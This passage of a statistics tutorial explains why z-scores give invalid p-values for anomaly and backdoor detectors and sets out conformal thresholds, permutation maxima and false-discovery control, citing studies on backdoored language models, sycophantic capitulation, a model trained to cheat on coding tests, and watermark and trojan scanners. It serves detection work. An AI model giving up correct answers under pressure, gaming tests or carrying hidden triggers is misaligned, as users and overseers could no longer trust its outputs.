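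Z-scores also depend on whether the benign spread is measured on single prompts or on group averages. The average of ten prompts can vary up to √10 ≈ 3.2 times less than a single prompt, so dividing by the spread of single prompts could shrink every group's z-score by that factor. The benign mean and spread also differ between models. A cosine distance of 0.01 would be 38 standard deviations above the benign mean in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tests, but 4.4 below it in one with a jailbreak backdoor.

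Read as Gaussian probabilities, z-scores of 40 and 204 would mean that benign prompts score this high about once in 10³⁵⁷ and once in 10⁹⁰⁶³ cases. No collection of 518 groups can support either number. They show only that the trigger prompts score far above the benign groups, and the Gaussian formula supplies all the rest. (The 518 groups can't have included the trigger prompts, incidentally, because the ceiling for a member of a baseline of that size is 22.7.)

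The z-scores rank the prompts in the same order as the raw distances, but their size is a poor guide for comparing two scores. In one of the jailbreak models, the trigger had a z-score of 34 by straight-line distance and 95 by cosine distance, yet straight-line distance ranked the prompt groups better. Its ranking quality was 0.91, against 0.80 for cosine distance, on a measure that equals 1 when the groups most relevant to the backdoor come first.

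This difficulty matters in practice when a score is near the cut-off. Haselhorst and colleagues use a cut-off of 1.645, the Gaussian value for the top 5 per cent. When they tested a DeepSeek model for political censorship, prompts about sensitive topics in China had a z-score of 1.76 by one measure, above the cut-off, and 0.85 by the other, below it.

The paper presents the method as a way of ranking prompts for a human auditor, which remains useful even when the z-scores have large errors. It gives three different values, 2.74, 3.01 and 5.01, for the cosine z-score of one group of prompts close to the Harry Potter trigger. Under a Gaussian distribution, the corresponding tail probabilities range from 1 in 330 to 1 in 3.7 million. An auditor working down the list from the top would probably read that group whichever value was correct.

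## Why a z-score does not yield a valid p-value

A z-score is the distance between a score and the mean, measured in standard deviations. To call a z-score of 3 a "0.135 per cent event", or to claim 99.9 per cent confidence, someone has to look up 3 in a table of the Gaussian distribution. The clean scores are used to calculate the mean and standard deviation but not to convert the z-score into a probability, so that probability describes a Gaussian, whatever the actual distribution of the scores.

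A p-value is *valid* if, for every t between 0 and 1, the share of clean items with a p-value of t or less is at most t. A p-value from a Gaussian table is valid only if clean scores exceed each cut-off no more often than Gaussian scores would.

### Three standard deviations in the running example

The running example has a mean of 1.649 and a standard deviation of 2.161, so the threshold for a z-score of 3 is 1.649 + 3 × 2.161 = 8.13. The logarithm of the scores is standard Gaussian, and the logarithm of 8.13 is 2.096, so 1.8 per cent of clean items exceed the threshold. That is 13 times the 0.135 per cent expected if the scores themselves were Gaussian. At a million clean outputs a day, the rule raises about 18,000 false alarms instead of 1,350.

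| z-score cut-off | Threshold | Gaussian share above it | Running example's share above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.81 | 15.9% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 5.97 | 2.28% | 3.7% |
| 3 | 8.13 | 0.135% | 1.8% |
| 4 | 10.29 | 0.0032% | 0.99% |
| 5 | 12.45 | 0.00003% | 0.58% |

Raising the cut-off reduces false alarms but makes the p-value less accurate. At a cut-off of 5, a Gaussian distribution would give one false alarm in 3.5 million clean outputs, but the running example gives one in about 170. Achieving a real rate of 0.135 per cent requires a cut-off of 8.5 standard deviations. At a cut-off of 1, the Gaussian p-value is too high rather than too low.

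These figures assume that the mean and standard deviation are known exactly. A small baseline adds the estimation error described in the previous section.

### A limit that holds for any distribution

There is a probability that one can attach to a z-score without knowing the shape of the distribution. Cantelli's inequality puts an upper limit on the share of scores that lie k or more standard deviations above the mean:

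share ≤ 1 / (1 + k²)

The proof takes a few lines. Let μ be the mean and σ the standard deviation, and pick any positive number u. Every score x that is at least kσ above the mean also satisfies (x − μ + u)² ≥ (kσ + u)². The average of (x − μ + u)² over all scores is σ² + u². A quantity that is never negative can reach a given level in at most a share of cases equal to its average divided by that level. The share of high scores is therefore at most

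(σ² + u²) / (kσ + u)²

This holds for every u, and the choice u = σ/k makes it smallest, which gives Cantelli's limit.

For k = 3 this is the 10 per cent limit mentioned in the previous section. A distribution reaches it when 90 per cent of scores lie a third of a standard deviation below the mean and the other 10 per cent, which the rule flags, lie three standard deviations above it. No lower limit is possible without an assumption about the distribution's shape. If the distribution has a single peak, the limit falls to 4.4 per cent, which is still 33 times the Gaussian figure.

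The inequality is too loose for setting thresholds. To guarantee a false-positive rate of at most 1 per cent, k has to be √99, or about 9.95, which puts the threshold for the running example at 23.1, although the true 99th percentile is 10.2. The rule would flag only 0.08 per cent of clean items and miss every anomaly that scored between 10.2 and 23.1. The team in an earlier section can read 100 false alarms per million outputs. The inequality would set their threshold at 218, when 41.2 would be enough.

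The guarantee also requires the true standard deviation, which is hard to estimate when scores are heavy-tailed. With 200 scores from the running example, the standard error of the sample variance is 75 per cent of the variance.

### What the central limit theorem covers

People usually justify using the Gaussian table with the central limit theorem. Under this theorem, the distribution of the average of independent values with finite variance approaches a Gaussian as the number of values grows.

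The central limit theorem does not justify a Gaussian p-value for a single item's score. A million clean scores give a very precise baseline mean, and the error in that mean is close to Gaussian, but the next output's score still comes from the same skewed distribution.

The argument is stronger when the score is itself an average, such as the log-perplexity of a text, which averages over tokens, but it depends on how many values are averaged. For n independent values, the skewness of the average is the skewness of one value divided by √n. The running example has a skewness of 6.18, so the average of 25 such scores has a skewness of 1.24. A cut-off of three standard deviations on that average would flag about 1.1 per cent of clean items, eight times the nominal rate. With 400 scores in each average, the skewness is 0.31 and the cut-off would flag about 0.4 per cent, nearly three times the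 nominal rate. It takes about 3,800 scores to reduce the skewness to 0.1.

Convergence is slow in the tail because the theorem limits only the absolute difference between the two distributions. A difference of a quarter of a percentage point hardly matters near the median, but it nearly triples a nominal rate of 0.135 per cent.

Tokens in a text aren't independent either. The standard deviation of an average is σ/√n only if the values are independent. If every token-level value occurs exactly twice, as in a text that repeats itself, the n values contain only as much information as n/2 independent values, and the true standard deviation of the average is √2 times what the formula gives. Even if the values are Gaussian, 1.7 per cent of clean texts will then have a z-score above 3.

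### False alarms in watermark detection

Watermark detection is a good test of these arguments because researchers in that field convert z-scores to p-values and know in advance how clean scores should behave. A text watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a provider adds to its language model's output. The clean items are texts without the watermark, and a false alarm can mean accusing a student of cheating.

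In the watermarking scheme of Kirchenbauer and colleagues, a secret key and the preceding k tokens determine a random part of the vocabulary, often a quarter, called the "green list". The model favours green tokens when it writes, and the detector counts them. If a quarter of the vocabulary is green, a human text of 256 tokens should contain about 64 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 6.9. The detector converts the excess over 64 into a z-score.

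Researchers had checked the false-positive rate of watermark detectors on only about 500 texts before *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Pierre Fernandez and colleagues, 2023) tested 100,000 Wikipedia passages. The passages were 256 tokens long and in many languages, and each was tested with ten secret keys, which gave a million results for every setting. None of the passages had a watermark, so the p-values should have been spread evenly between 0 and 1, but they were not, and the realised false-positive rates were much higher than the nominal ones. Fernandez also describes the work in his doctoral thesis, *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025).

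The first remedy was to replace the Gaussian with the exact distribution. If each token is green with probability 1/4, independently of the others, the number of green tokens follows a binomial distribution, and the p-value is the binomial probability of a count at least as high as the one observed. The other scheme tested, by Aaronson and Kirchner, assigns each token a secret random number r between 0 and 1, and the detector sums −ln(1 − r) over all tokens. Each term follows an exponential distribution, and the sum of T terms follows a Gamma distribution with shape T.

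The Gaussian approximation matters more at lower false-alarm rates. With 97 green tokens out of 256, the z-score is 4.76 and the Gaussian p-value is just under one in a million, but the binomial p-value is 3.5 in a million. For the Gamma-distributed score, a Gaussian threshold set for one false alarm in a million would produce about six. If the threshold were set for a rate of 1 per cent, the actual rate would be 1.25 per cent, an error few people would notice.

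Fernandez reports that false alarms remained too frequent even with the exact tests, because real text repeats itself. In a Wikipedia list of insect species in the genus *Nesothrips*, for example, the same few tokens open every line, and the key classifies them the same way each time. If a repeated token is green, the detector counts it as new evidence on every line. When the two preceding tokens determined which tokens were green, this unwatermarked text got a p-value of 10⁻²¹. Under the binomial formula, about 136 green tokens out of 256 would give the same p-value.

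The second remedy was to count each combination of a token and its k preceding tokens only once per text. With both remedies, the observed rates matched the nominal ones, except for a slight excess when the green list did not depend on preceding tokens. Increasing k also reduces repetition, but k would have to be far above 8, and editing a single word would then spoil the evidence from many tokens after it.

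Wang and Li (2026), in *ByteMark*, found the same effect with a newer watermark. Theirs works on bytes, the units in which computers store text, so that one detector can serve models with different tokens. The secret key turns each byte, together with up to eight bytes before it, into a number between 0 and 1. In text that does not depend on the key, these numbers behave like independent draws from a flat distribution with mean 1/2 and variance 1/12. If m is the number of distinct combinations and ū the average of their numbers, the z-score is

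z = √(12m) × (ū − 1/2)

A flat distribution is symmetric and has no tails, so averages of samples from it approach a Gaussian quickly. Wang and Li give the exact distribution of the sum, which yields a threshold for any false-positive rate without calibration data.

The detector was tested on human texts of up to 400 characters with five keys and compared with a version that counted every repetition as new evidence. The table shows the share of human texts above each cut-off.

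| Human text | Repetitions | Standard deviation of z | z above 2 | z above 3 | z above 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian prediction | – | 1 | 2.28% | 0.135% | 0.003% |
| Chinese web pages | Counted every time | 1.33 | 5.1% | 1.3% | 0.48% |
| Chinese web pages | Counted once | 0.98 | 1.9% | 0.08% | 0% |
| German web pages | Counted every time | 1.14 | 4.0% | 0.63% | 0% |
| German web pages | Counted once | 0.98 | 2.1% | 0.08% | 0% |

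Counting each repetition only once brought the rate at a cut-off of 2 to between 1.9 and 2.4 per cent on all five collections of text, including three in English. So the z-score gave a nearly valid p-value here, but only because the designers generated the random numbers themselves and knew their distribution. Nobody knows the distribution of perplexities or activation distances in this way.

Keeping the repetitions and dividing the Chinese z-scores by their standard deviation of 1.33 would correct the bulk of the distribution but not the tail. A Gaussian with that standard deviation has 1.2 per cent of its values above 3, close to the observed 1.3 per cent, but only 0.13 per cent above 4, compared with the observed 0.48 per cent. A minority of very repetitive texts probably produces most of the extreme scores, and dividing every score by the same number cannot correct for that.

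Some new detectors still take their false-positive rates from the Gaussian table. *SLAM* (Harel-Canada and Sahai, 2026) describes a watermark that nudges a model's activations towards certain grammatical structures, such as the passive voice. The detector computes a text's z-score using the mean and standard deviation of 100 texts that the same model wrote without the watermark. It flags the text at a z-score of 2, and the paper gives the false-positive rate as 2.3 per cent, the Gaussian figure.

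In a check on 100 texts, the flag rate was reported to be consistent with 2.3 per cent to within about one percentage point. A sample of 100 can't support that precision. The standard error is 1.5 points, and if the true rate were 5 per cent, there would still be a 44 per cent chance of seeing four flags or fewer. The check also reused the texts that had set the mean and standard deviation, and it did not cover human writing, for which the rate could be quite different.

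The detector combines seven directions in the activations and drops any with a z-score below 0.5. Dropping them may be harmless, since a rough calculation for seven independent Gaussian directions still gives a false-positive rate of about 2 per cent. The greater risk is that the directions may not be independent and Gaussian, and testing this requires more clean texts.

### When the Gaussian threshold is too high

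The z-score has mostly flagged too many scores so far, but it flags too few when the distribution has other shapes. If a classifier's scores have a mean of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.05 and cannot exceed 1, no score can have a z-score above 1, so a cut-off of 2 or 3 never flags anything.

Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) ran into this problem in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, a study of sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. They asked models factual questions and objected to the answers, for example with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" They wanted to know whether a model's activations showed when it was about to give up a correct answer.

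One part of the study examined attention heads, which move information from one token to another. For each head, the study computed the average difference in activations between cases where the model gave in and cases where it held firm, then used AUROC to measure how well this difference separated the two groups on questions not used to compute it.

Random labels can give a high AUROC by luck, so they built a baseline by shuffling the labels "gave in" and "held firm" among the answers to each question and repeating the whole calculation 200 times. To pass, a head's AUROC had to exceed both the mean plus two standard deviations of its own shuffled results and a second threshold that allowed for the number of heads.

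The best of the 784 heads in Qwen2.5-7B reached an AUROC of 0.840, above the 0.821 threshold for the best of all 784 heads. It still failed, because its individual threshold, its own mean plus two standard deviations, was 0.924. The threshold for the best of 784 heads should be higher than the threshold for one head in isolation, but here it was lower. The same reversal affected 150 of the 784 heads. Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B also failed only because of the two-standard-deviation rule.

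Aamir and Bin Adil attribute this to heavy tails in the shuffled results. The results cannot have heavy tails in the sense used so far, because an AUROC always lies between 0 and 1. A wide distribution with no tails can produce the same failure, and it also fits their numbers. If the shuffled results for the best head centred on 0.5, a threshold of 0.924 implies a standard deviation of 0.21. Values spread evenly between 0.13 and 0.87 would have that standard deviation. About 6 per cent of them would lie above 0.821, but none would reach 0.924, which is two standard deviations above the mean.

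The two-standard-deviation rule rejected a head even though shuffled labels would rarely have matched its score. Aamir and Bin Adil had committed to both thresholds before collecting data, so they kept the failure as their main result and reported the outcome under the second threshold alongside it. They advise others to drop the two-standard-deviation rule for such searches.

### The permutation maximum

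The second threshold comes from a *permutation maximum*, which needs no assumption about shape:

1. Shuffle the labels within each question.
2. Recompute the AUROC of all 784 heads with the same shuffled labels.
3. Write down only the highest of the 784 values.
4. Repeat this 200 times and take the 95th percentile of the 200 highest values.

If the labels are unrelated to the activations, the top score across heads is no more likely to be high with the real labels than with shuffled ones, so the chance that at least one head passes is about 5 per cent. Using the same shuffle for all heads preserves the dependence between them, so heads that do similar things don't make the threshold stricter than necessary.

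The method also needs much less computation. Under the Bonferroni correction, each head would be tested at the 5/784 = 0.0064 per cent level. An event that rare occurs about once in 15,700 shuffles, so 200 shuffles would be too few to find the threshold by counting. For the maximum, 10 of the 200 shuffles lie above the threshold, though the estimate is still rough, with a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points in the false-alarm rate.

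Wang and Li recommend a similar approach for older watermarks when it is unknown which model wrote a text and the detector has to try several models' tokenisers. The detector scores each clean text with every tokeniser, keeps the highest score, and sets the threshold from these highest scores. Without this correction, trying six tokenisers, each at a 1 per cent false-positive rate, flagged between 5.4 and 5.8 per cent of human texts, almost as many as six independent tests would.

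One weakness is that all heads share the same threshold, which is influenced most by the heads whose shuffled results vary most. A head with a narrow spread could score far above all its own shuffled results and still fall below the threshold. Ranking each head's result among its own shuffled results, and then taking the most extreme rank across heads, would treat the heads more equally, but it needs many more shuffles.

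The 5 per cent false-pass rate also applies to each model separately, so the chance of at least one false pass across the study's eight models would be 34 per cent if the tests were independent. Qwen2.5-3B passed by 0.006, with three heads scattered across layers 2, 29 and 35, and Aamir and Bin Adil regard that result as noise.

A low p-value from shuffling doesn't explain why the labels and activations are connected. In Qwen2.5-7B, 57 per cent of the heads in the first layer exceeded their own two-standard-deviation thresholds, although a layer that early is very unlikely to contain the model's decision to give in. In this study, any two answers to the same question always followed different kinds of objection, so some heads may have been responding to the objection's wording.

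### A threshold for trojaned classifiers

*Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) uses a fitted distribution to decide whether an image classifier contains a backdoor, or trojan. Its scanner, TRODO, shows the classifier images unlike those it was trained on, then changes the pixels slightly to make the classifier more confident. Confidence should rise more in a classifier with a backdoor, because training on the attacker's trigger leaves regions where the classifier mistakes such images for ones like its training data. The classifier's score is the average rise in confidence over all the images.

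The threshold comes from one other classifier that the scanner's user knows to be clean. The user records the rise S for individual images, converts it to −ln(1 − S), and fits a truncated Gaussian, which is a Gaussian with part of its range cut off. The threshold is the value that the largest of 50 such scores would stay below 95 per cent of the time. If the scores are independent, each one has to stay below it with probability

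0.95^(1/50) = 0.99897

The threshold is therefore set so that about one clean score in 975 should exceed it. If the fit uses the same 50 scores, as the description suggests, it includes no data that far out, so the threshold's position is extrapolated from the fitted curve.

If a Gaussian is truncated at zero, its tail falls at least as fast as an exponential. For scores shaped like those in the running example, the best-fitting member of this family is the exponential limit with a mean of 1.65, which gives a threshold of 1.65 × ln 975 = 11.3. About 0.76 per cent of clean scores exceed that threshold, so the chance that at least one of 50 does is 32 per cent instead of 5.

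The conversion to −ln(1 − S) makes long tails more likely because it stretches differences near 1, much as the logit does. If the original rises were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the converted ones would follow an exponential distribution, which has the longest tail that the truncated Gaussian can fit.

Even an accurate curve would not give the scanner's false-positive rate on new classifiers. The 50 scores come from 50 images and one clean classifier, whereas the scanner judges each new classifier by an average over many images. Averages vary much less than single scores, so a threshold meant for the largest of 50 single scores could be far too high for them. But clean classifiers also differ in architecture and training data, and one classifier cannot show how much this changes the average, so the threshold could instead be too low. The 5 per cent figure does not show which error is larger.

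The main results don't show the false-positive rate because Mirzaei and colleagues report them as accuracy, which combines false alarms and misses. For each data set and type of attack, they tested 160 clean classifiers and 160 with backdoors. With a few clean training images available, the average accuracy was 90.7 per cent against attacks that steer every triggered image to one label, or about 30 errors in 320 classifiers. The false-positive rate could therefore be anywhere from zero, if all the errors were misses, to about 19 per cent, if all were false alarms.

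Accuracy also depended on the images used to set the threshold and compute the scores. For classifiers of handwritten digits, it was 94.6 per cent with pictures of clothing and 70.9 per cent with photographs of animals and vehicles. Changing the images also changes the size of the pixel adjustments, so the threshold may not be the cause of the difference.

The 160 clean classifiers would allow a direct check of the nominal 5 per cent rate. If that rate applied to classifiers, about 8 of them should score above the threshold.

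## Setting the threshold at a high percentile

A percentile rule takes the false-alarm rate from the clean scores instead of a Gaussian table. It uses only the ranks of the scores, so it works as well for a skewed or heavy-tailed distribution as for a Gaussian.

### The guarantee from ranks

A small correction makes the rule exact. For n clean scores and a target false-positive rate α, use the k-th smallest clean score as the threshold, where

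k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. With 999 clean scores and a target of 1 per cent, k is 990, which is the tenth-largest score.

The guarantee requires the old clean scores and the new one to be *exchangeable*, meaning that their joint distribution doesn't depend on their order. Independent draws from the same distribution are exchangeable, whatever its shape. Assume for now that no two scores are equal. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks in the combined list. It exceeds the k-th smallest clean score only if it takes one of the top n + 1 − k ranks, which has probability

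(n + 1 − k) / (n + 1) ≤ α

because k is at least (n + 1)(1 − α). Statisticians call this a *conformal threshold*, after conformal prediction, a family of methods that derive guarantees from ranks. The rule is not much stricter than it has to be. Vejling, Pandey and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition*, give a lower limit which implies that, without ties, the probability falls short of α by less than 1/(n + 1).

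The same argument gives each new item a *conformal p-value*:

p = (1 + number of clean scores at least as high) / (n + 1)

The 1 in the numerator counts the new item itself. Without it, an item that scored higher than every baseline item would have a p-value of zero, which can't be justified from a finite baseline. In the running example, about 2 of 200 clean scores would be 10 or higher, so a score of 10 would typically have a p-value of 3/201 = 0.015, compared with the true value of 0.011.

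Flagging every item with a p-value of α or less is the same as using the conformal threshold. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so an α of 1 per cent requires at least 99 clean scores and an α of 0.1 per cent requires 999. With fewer, the rule flags nothing. Bashari and colleagues found this when they kept at most 50 labelled items as their baseline. A lower α requires more clean scores or a model of the tail, which the next section covers.

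### The average rate and the rate in hand

With 200 clean scores and a target of 1 per cent, k is 199, so the threshold is the second-largest score. The realised false-positive rate averages 2/201, or 1.0 per cent, over all possible baselines. As with z-scores, though, the rate from a single baseline can be far from the average.

The realised rate is above r whenever fewer than two of the 200 clean scores fall in the top share r of the true distribution. The probability of this is

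(1 − r)²⁰⁰ + 200 r (1 − r)¹⁹⁹

which equals 0.05 at r = 2.35 per cent. One baseline in twenty therefore gives a false-positive rate above 2.35 per cent, and another one in twenty gives a rate below 0.18 per cent. In the running example, these rates correspond to thresholds of 7.3 and 18.4, on either side of the true 99th percentile of 10.2.

This spread comes from assuming nothing about the shape of the distribution. An engineer who knew that the logarithms of the scores were Gaussian could estimate their mean and standard deviation from the same 200 scores. The resulting threshold would lie between 8.2 and 12.8 nine times out of ten.

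A team that wants assurance about its own threshold can use a *tolerance limit*, which keeps the realised false-positive rate below the target with a stated confidence. The simplest tolerance limit is the largest clean score. It lies below the true 99th percentile only if all n clean scores do, which has probability 0.99ⁿ. This probability falls below 5 per cent at n = 299, so 95 per cent confidence requires at least 299 clean scores. The 99.9th percentile requires at least 2,995.

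The next table compares the two kinds of threshold for a target of 1 per cent.

| Clean scores | Threshold for 1% on average | Realised rate in 90% of baselines | Threshold for at most 1% with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | Largest score | 0.05–2.98% | Not possible |
| 200 | 2nd largest | 0.18–2.35% | Not possible |
| 500 | 5th largest | 0.39–1.82% | 2nd largest |
| 1,000 | 10th largest | 0.54–1.57% | 5th largest |
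| 2,000 | 20th largest | 0.66–1.39% | 13th largest |
| 10,000 | 100th largest | 0.84–1.17% | 84th largest |

The extra confidence requires a higher threshold, which misses more anomalies. With 2,000 clean scores, setting the threshold at the 13th largest gives an average false-positive rate of 0.65 per cent, about a third below the rate the team was willing to accept. The higher threshold is worthwhile when a false-positive rate of 1.4 per cent would overwhelm the reviewers. Otherwise, a guarantee on the average rate is usually enough.

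Ordinary software provides neither guarantee. By default, NumPy, the standard numerical library for Python, places the 99th percentile at position 1 + 0.99(n − 1) in the sorted list of n scores and interpolates between the neighbouring scores. For 200 scores this is position 198.01, almost exactly the third-largest score, and the realised rate averages about 1.5 per cent. For 2,000 scores the average is 1.05 per cent, so the error hardly matters.

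The default is more dangerous at extreme percentiles, because it returns a number even when there are too few scores to estimate the percentile. For the 99.9th percentile of 200 scores, it returns a value between the two largest, which gives an average false-positive rate of at least 0.5 per cent, or five times the target. The effect is small at moderate percentiles. Min and colleagues' detector used the 90th percentile of 200 scores, where the default would add only 0.4 points to the false-positive rate, far less than the overshoot of 2.5 to 5.7 points they observed.

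### Tied scores

Ties are common when a language model is asked to give the score as a number. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, tested three models as e-mail filters. BERT, a small model they trained for the task, produced 1,176 different scores. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, which they asked for the probability that an e-mail was phishing, produced only 11 and 10 different scores.

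For each model, they set a conformal threshold at 1 per cent using 2,000 legitimate e-mails. They also tuned a second threshold to the same target on a separate validation set. The table shows the results on 3,911 new legitimate e-mails and 4,080 phishing or spam e-mails.

| Model | Tuned threshold: false positives | Tuned threshold: detections | Conformal threshold: false positives | Conformal threshold: detections |
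|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.8% | 99.6% | 0.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.0% | 93.8% | 0.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 88.7% | 0.1% | 56.4% |

Sampling error cannot explain the 4.0 per cent for Claude. The validation set contained 1,705 legitimate e-mails, so a threshold that met the target could have flagged at most 17 of them. A threshold with a true rate of 4 per cent would have flagged about 68. A more likely explanation is that many legitimate e-mails shared the score at the 99th percentile, and the tuned rule flagged everything at or above that score, while the conformal rule flags only what lies above it. If so, the result is due more to how each rule handles ties than to the correction from n to n + 1, which shifts the threshold by about one rank.

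The conformal guarantee still holds when scores are tied, because the p-value counts every clean score that ties with the new item's score and so can only be too high. However, ties can reduce the number of detections. The available thresholds for GPT-4o flagged either 0.1 or 1.5 per cent of legitimate e-mails. With a 1 per cent target, the conformal rule was limited to the 0.1 per cent threshold and lost more than a third of the detections. Bista and colleagues conclude that they would not deploy this scorer at that target.

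They tried two remedies. The first was to average three GPT-4o answers generated with some randomness, which produced 105 different scores instead of the 33 from a single random answer. Detection rose from 28.5 to 73.2 per cent, with false positives steady at about 0.5 per cent. The second was to break ties at random. This detected 80.0 per cent of the bad e-mails with a false-positive rate of 1.1 per cent, but 17.2 per cent of the decisions depended on the random draw. The filter could therefore block an e-mail on one run and pass it on the next, which reviewers may find hard to defend.

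At a phishing rate of 2 per cent, the paper's conformal threshold for BERT saved 25 false alarms per 10,000 e-mails. But both BERT thresholds already kept false positives below the 1 per cent target, so the saving came from a slightly higher threshold, which the tuned method could also have produced. The paper also reports that the false-positive rate varied by 0.6 points between random baselines of 100 e-mails and not at all between baselines of 2,000. The rate didn't vary at 2,000 because each baseline was the entire calibration set. With freshly collected baselines of that size, it would vary by about 0.2 points.

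### Repeated prompts and unfamiliar items

Using several outputs from the same prompt can break exchangeability. Suppose the 200 clean scores come from 20 prompts with 10 outputs each, and all outputs from a prompt have the same score. The second-largest score then equals the largest, and an output from a new prompt exceeds it with probability 1/21, or 4.8 per cent, whereas the formula gives 1 per cent. Twenty prompts are therefore too few to set a threshold at 1 per cent.

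Even with a very large baseline, a threshold can miss its intended false-alarm rate if the baseline segments are dependent or unlike later data. *DANTE* (Cirfeta, 2026) describes a system that searches gravitational-wave recordings for unusual disturbances. Its first version set the threshold at the 99th percentile of scores from 150,000 segments, each 32 seconds long and believed to be ordinary. Cirfeta avoided a parametric model of the tail because the scores were strongly skewed. If the segments were independent and typical of later data, the realised rate would normally be within 0.03 percentage points of the intended 1 per cent.

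Cirfeta claims much less for this threshold, which fixes the share of calibration segments above it but "does not by itself establish" a false-positive rate on new data or independence between segments. The checks used to select the calibration segments could not prove that those segments contained only steady background noise. The threshold also does not limit the number of false alarms in a long search, since 100,000 ordinary segments would still produce about 1,000.

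New items must also go through the same scoring code. A fault in DANTE gave 169 later segments too little surrounding data, and correcting it changed all 169 scores. With the thresholds unchanged, 97 segments went from "escalate" to "routine".

*TOKENSCANNER* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) applies a percentile rule to whole LoRA adapters instead of single outputs. These adapters are small sets of extra weights for image generators that people share online, and some may contain backdoors. The scanner measures how strongly an adapter reacts to each word or word fragment the model knows, since a hidden trigger should stand out. Each of three adapter types has its own threshold, set at the 90th percentile of the scores of benign reference adapters (200 in total).

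On 840 fresh benign adapters from public sites, thresholds at the 85th, 90th and 95th percentiles gave false-positive rates of 14.5, 10.95 and 5.2 per cent, close to the nominal 15, 10 and 5 per cent. Another set of reference scores might not match as closely, because estimating the 90th percentile from 200 scores leaves a sampling error of about 2 percentage points.

Liu and Zhang also trained their own benign adapters, 120 for each applicable type of attack, using the same settings as for the backdoored ones. The scanner flagged none of them. If the true false-alarm rate were 10 per cent, the chance of seeing no flags in even one group of 120 would be about 1 in 300,000. Their adapters were evidently not exchangeable with the public ones in the reference set. The difference reduced false alarms here, but it could just as well have increased them.

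According to Bista and colleagues, if such a shift in the clean distribution changes the probability of every event by at most ε, the average false-positive rate is at most α + ε. In practice nobody knows ε, so the team has to test the threshold on recent clean data, as a later section describes.

A percentile threshold, like any threshold set on clean scores alone, does not guarantee a detection rate. Raising Liu and Zhang's threshold from the 85th to the 90th percentile lowered detection only from 96.7 to 96.6 per cent, but raising it to the 95th lowered detection to 84.3 per cent.

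### Controlling the share of false flags

Reviewers often care less about the share of clean items flagged than about the share of flagged items that turn out to be clean. The average of this second share is the *false discovery rate*, counting it as zero when the rule flags nothing. The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* keeps it below a chosen level q for a batch of K items:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
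2. Compare the j-th smallest with q × j/K.
3. Find the largest j for which the p-value is within its limit, and flag the items with the j smallest p-values.

With ten outputs, q = 10 per cent and a baseline of 999 clean scores, the limits are 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.10. Suppose the p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.034, 0.038, 0.17 and five above 0.2. The third exceeds its limit of 0.03, but the fourth is within its limit of 0.04, so the procedure flags all four. A fixed cut-off at 0.01 would flag only the first two.

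The standard proof assumes independent p-values, but conformal p-values computed from the same baseline are not independent. If the baseline happens to contain too few high scores, every new item's p-value tends to be too small. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2023) showed that the limit on the false discovery rate still holds because the dependence is positive, meaning roughly that a low p-value for one clean item makes low p-values for the others more likely. This guarantee is again an average over baselines, so the paper also offers adjusted p-values that are valid for the particular baseline being used.

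Flagging rare anomalies takes a large baseline. Flagging ten outputs in a million at q = 10 per cent requires the tenth-smallest p-value to be at most 0.1 × 10/1,000,000, or one in a million. A conformal p-value can be that small only if the baseline contains at least 999,999 clean scores.

Small batches avoid that requirement, but many of the flagged batches may contain no anomalies. In a batch with no anomalies, every flag is false, and the procedure may flag something in up to a fraction q of these batches. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 batches contain one anomaly each and the procedure finds them all. At q = 10 per cent, up to 98 of the 980 clean batches could also be flagged, so most of the flagged batches could be clean even though the false discovery rate, averaged over batches, is within its limit.

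*GridAnchor* (Bahi and Masrur, 2026) describes a system that checks the numbers AI agents pass to each other while controlling a simulated power grid. The system computes conformal p-values separately for six types of number, then applies Benjamini–Hochberg to all the p-values from each 15-minute step. The false-positive rate was 5.1 per cent, close to the nominal 5 per cent, but the false discovery rate was 18.1 per cent, well above its 10 per cent target.

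Bahi and Masrur call the independence their proof requires "an idealization", since all the numbers in a step describe the same grid. Dependence may have caused the excess, but there are other possible causes. They measured the 5.1 per cent only in steps without injected errors. In the other steps, an error in one agent's message could slightly alter the next agent's numbers. Changes within the tolerance did not count as errors, so a flag on such a number could count as a false discovery even though it reflected a real disturbance. If they pooled the flags from all steps, the many clean steps would also raise the share of flags that were false.

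The same procedure can combine several scores for a single item. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, use it to predict whether a model will answer a question incorrectly. Their clean baseline consists of questions for which at least 18 of 20 sampled answers resembled the reference answer. For each of K uncertainty scores they compute a conformal p-value, and they raise an alarm if, for any j, the j-th smallest is at most

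α × j / ( K × (1 + ε) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K) )

The sum in the denominator allows for any kind of dependence between the scores. If the baseline is large enough, the small margin ε (unrelated to the shift above) makes the guarantee apply to the particular baseline used, with a chosen level of confidence. The required size depends on α, ε, K and the confidence level, but not on the model or the questions.

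With many scores, these limits require a very large baseline. For the 32 layer statistics considered earlier and a target of 1 per cent, one layer could raise an alarm by itself only with a baseline of about 13,000 examples, even without the margin. The Bonferroni correction would need 3,199 examples. An alarm based on moderately low p-values in many layers would need fewer.

Even when the false discovery rate is on target, the share of false flags in a particular batch can be much higher. In *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference*, Song, Jin and Candès (2026) point out that teams also tend to adjust q after seeing how many items it flags, which invalidates the guarantee. They propose an upper limit on the share of false flags that holds for all cut-offs at once.

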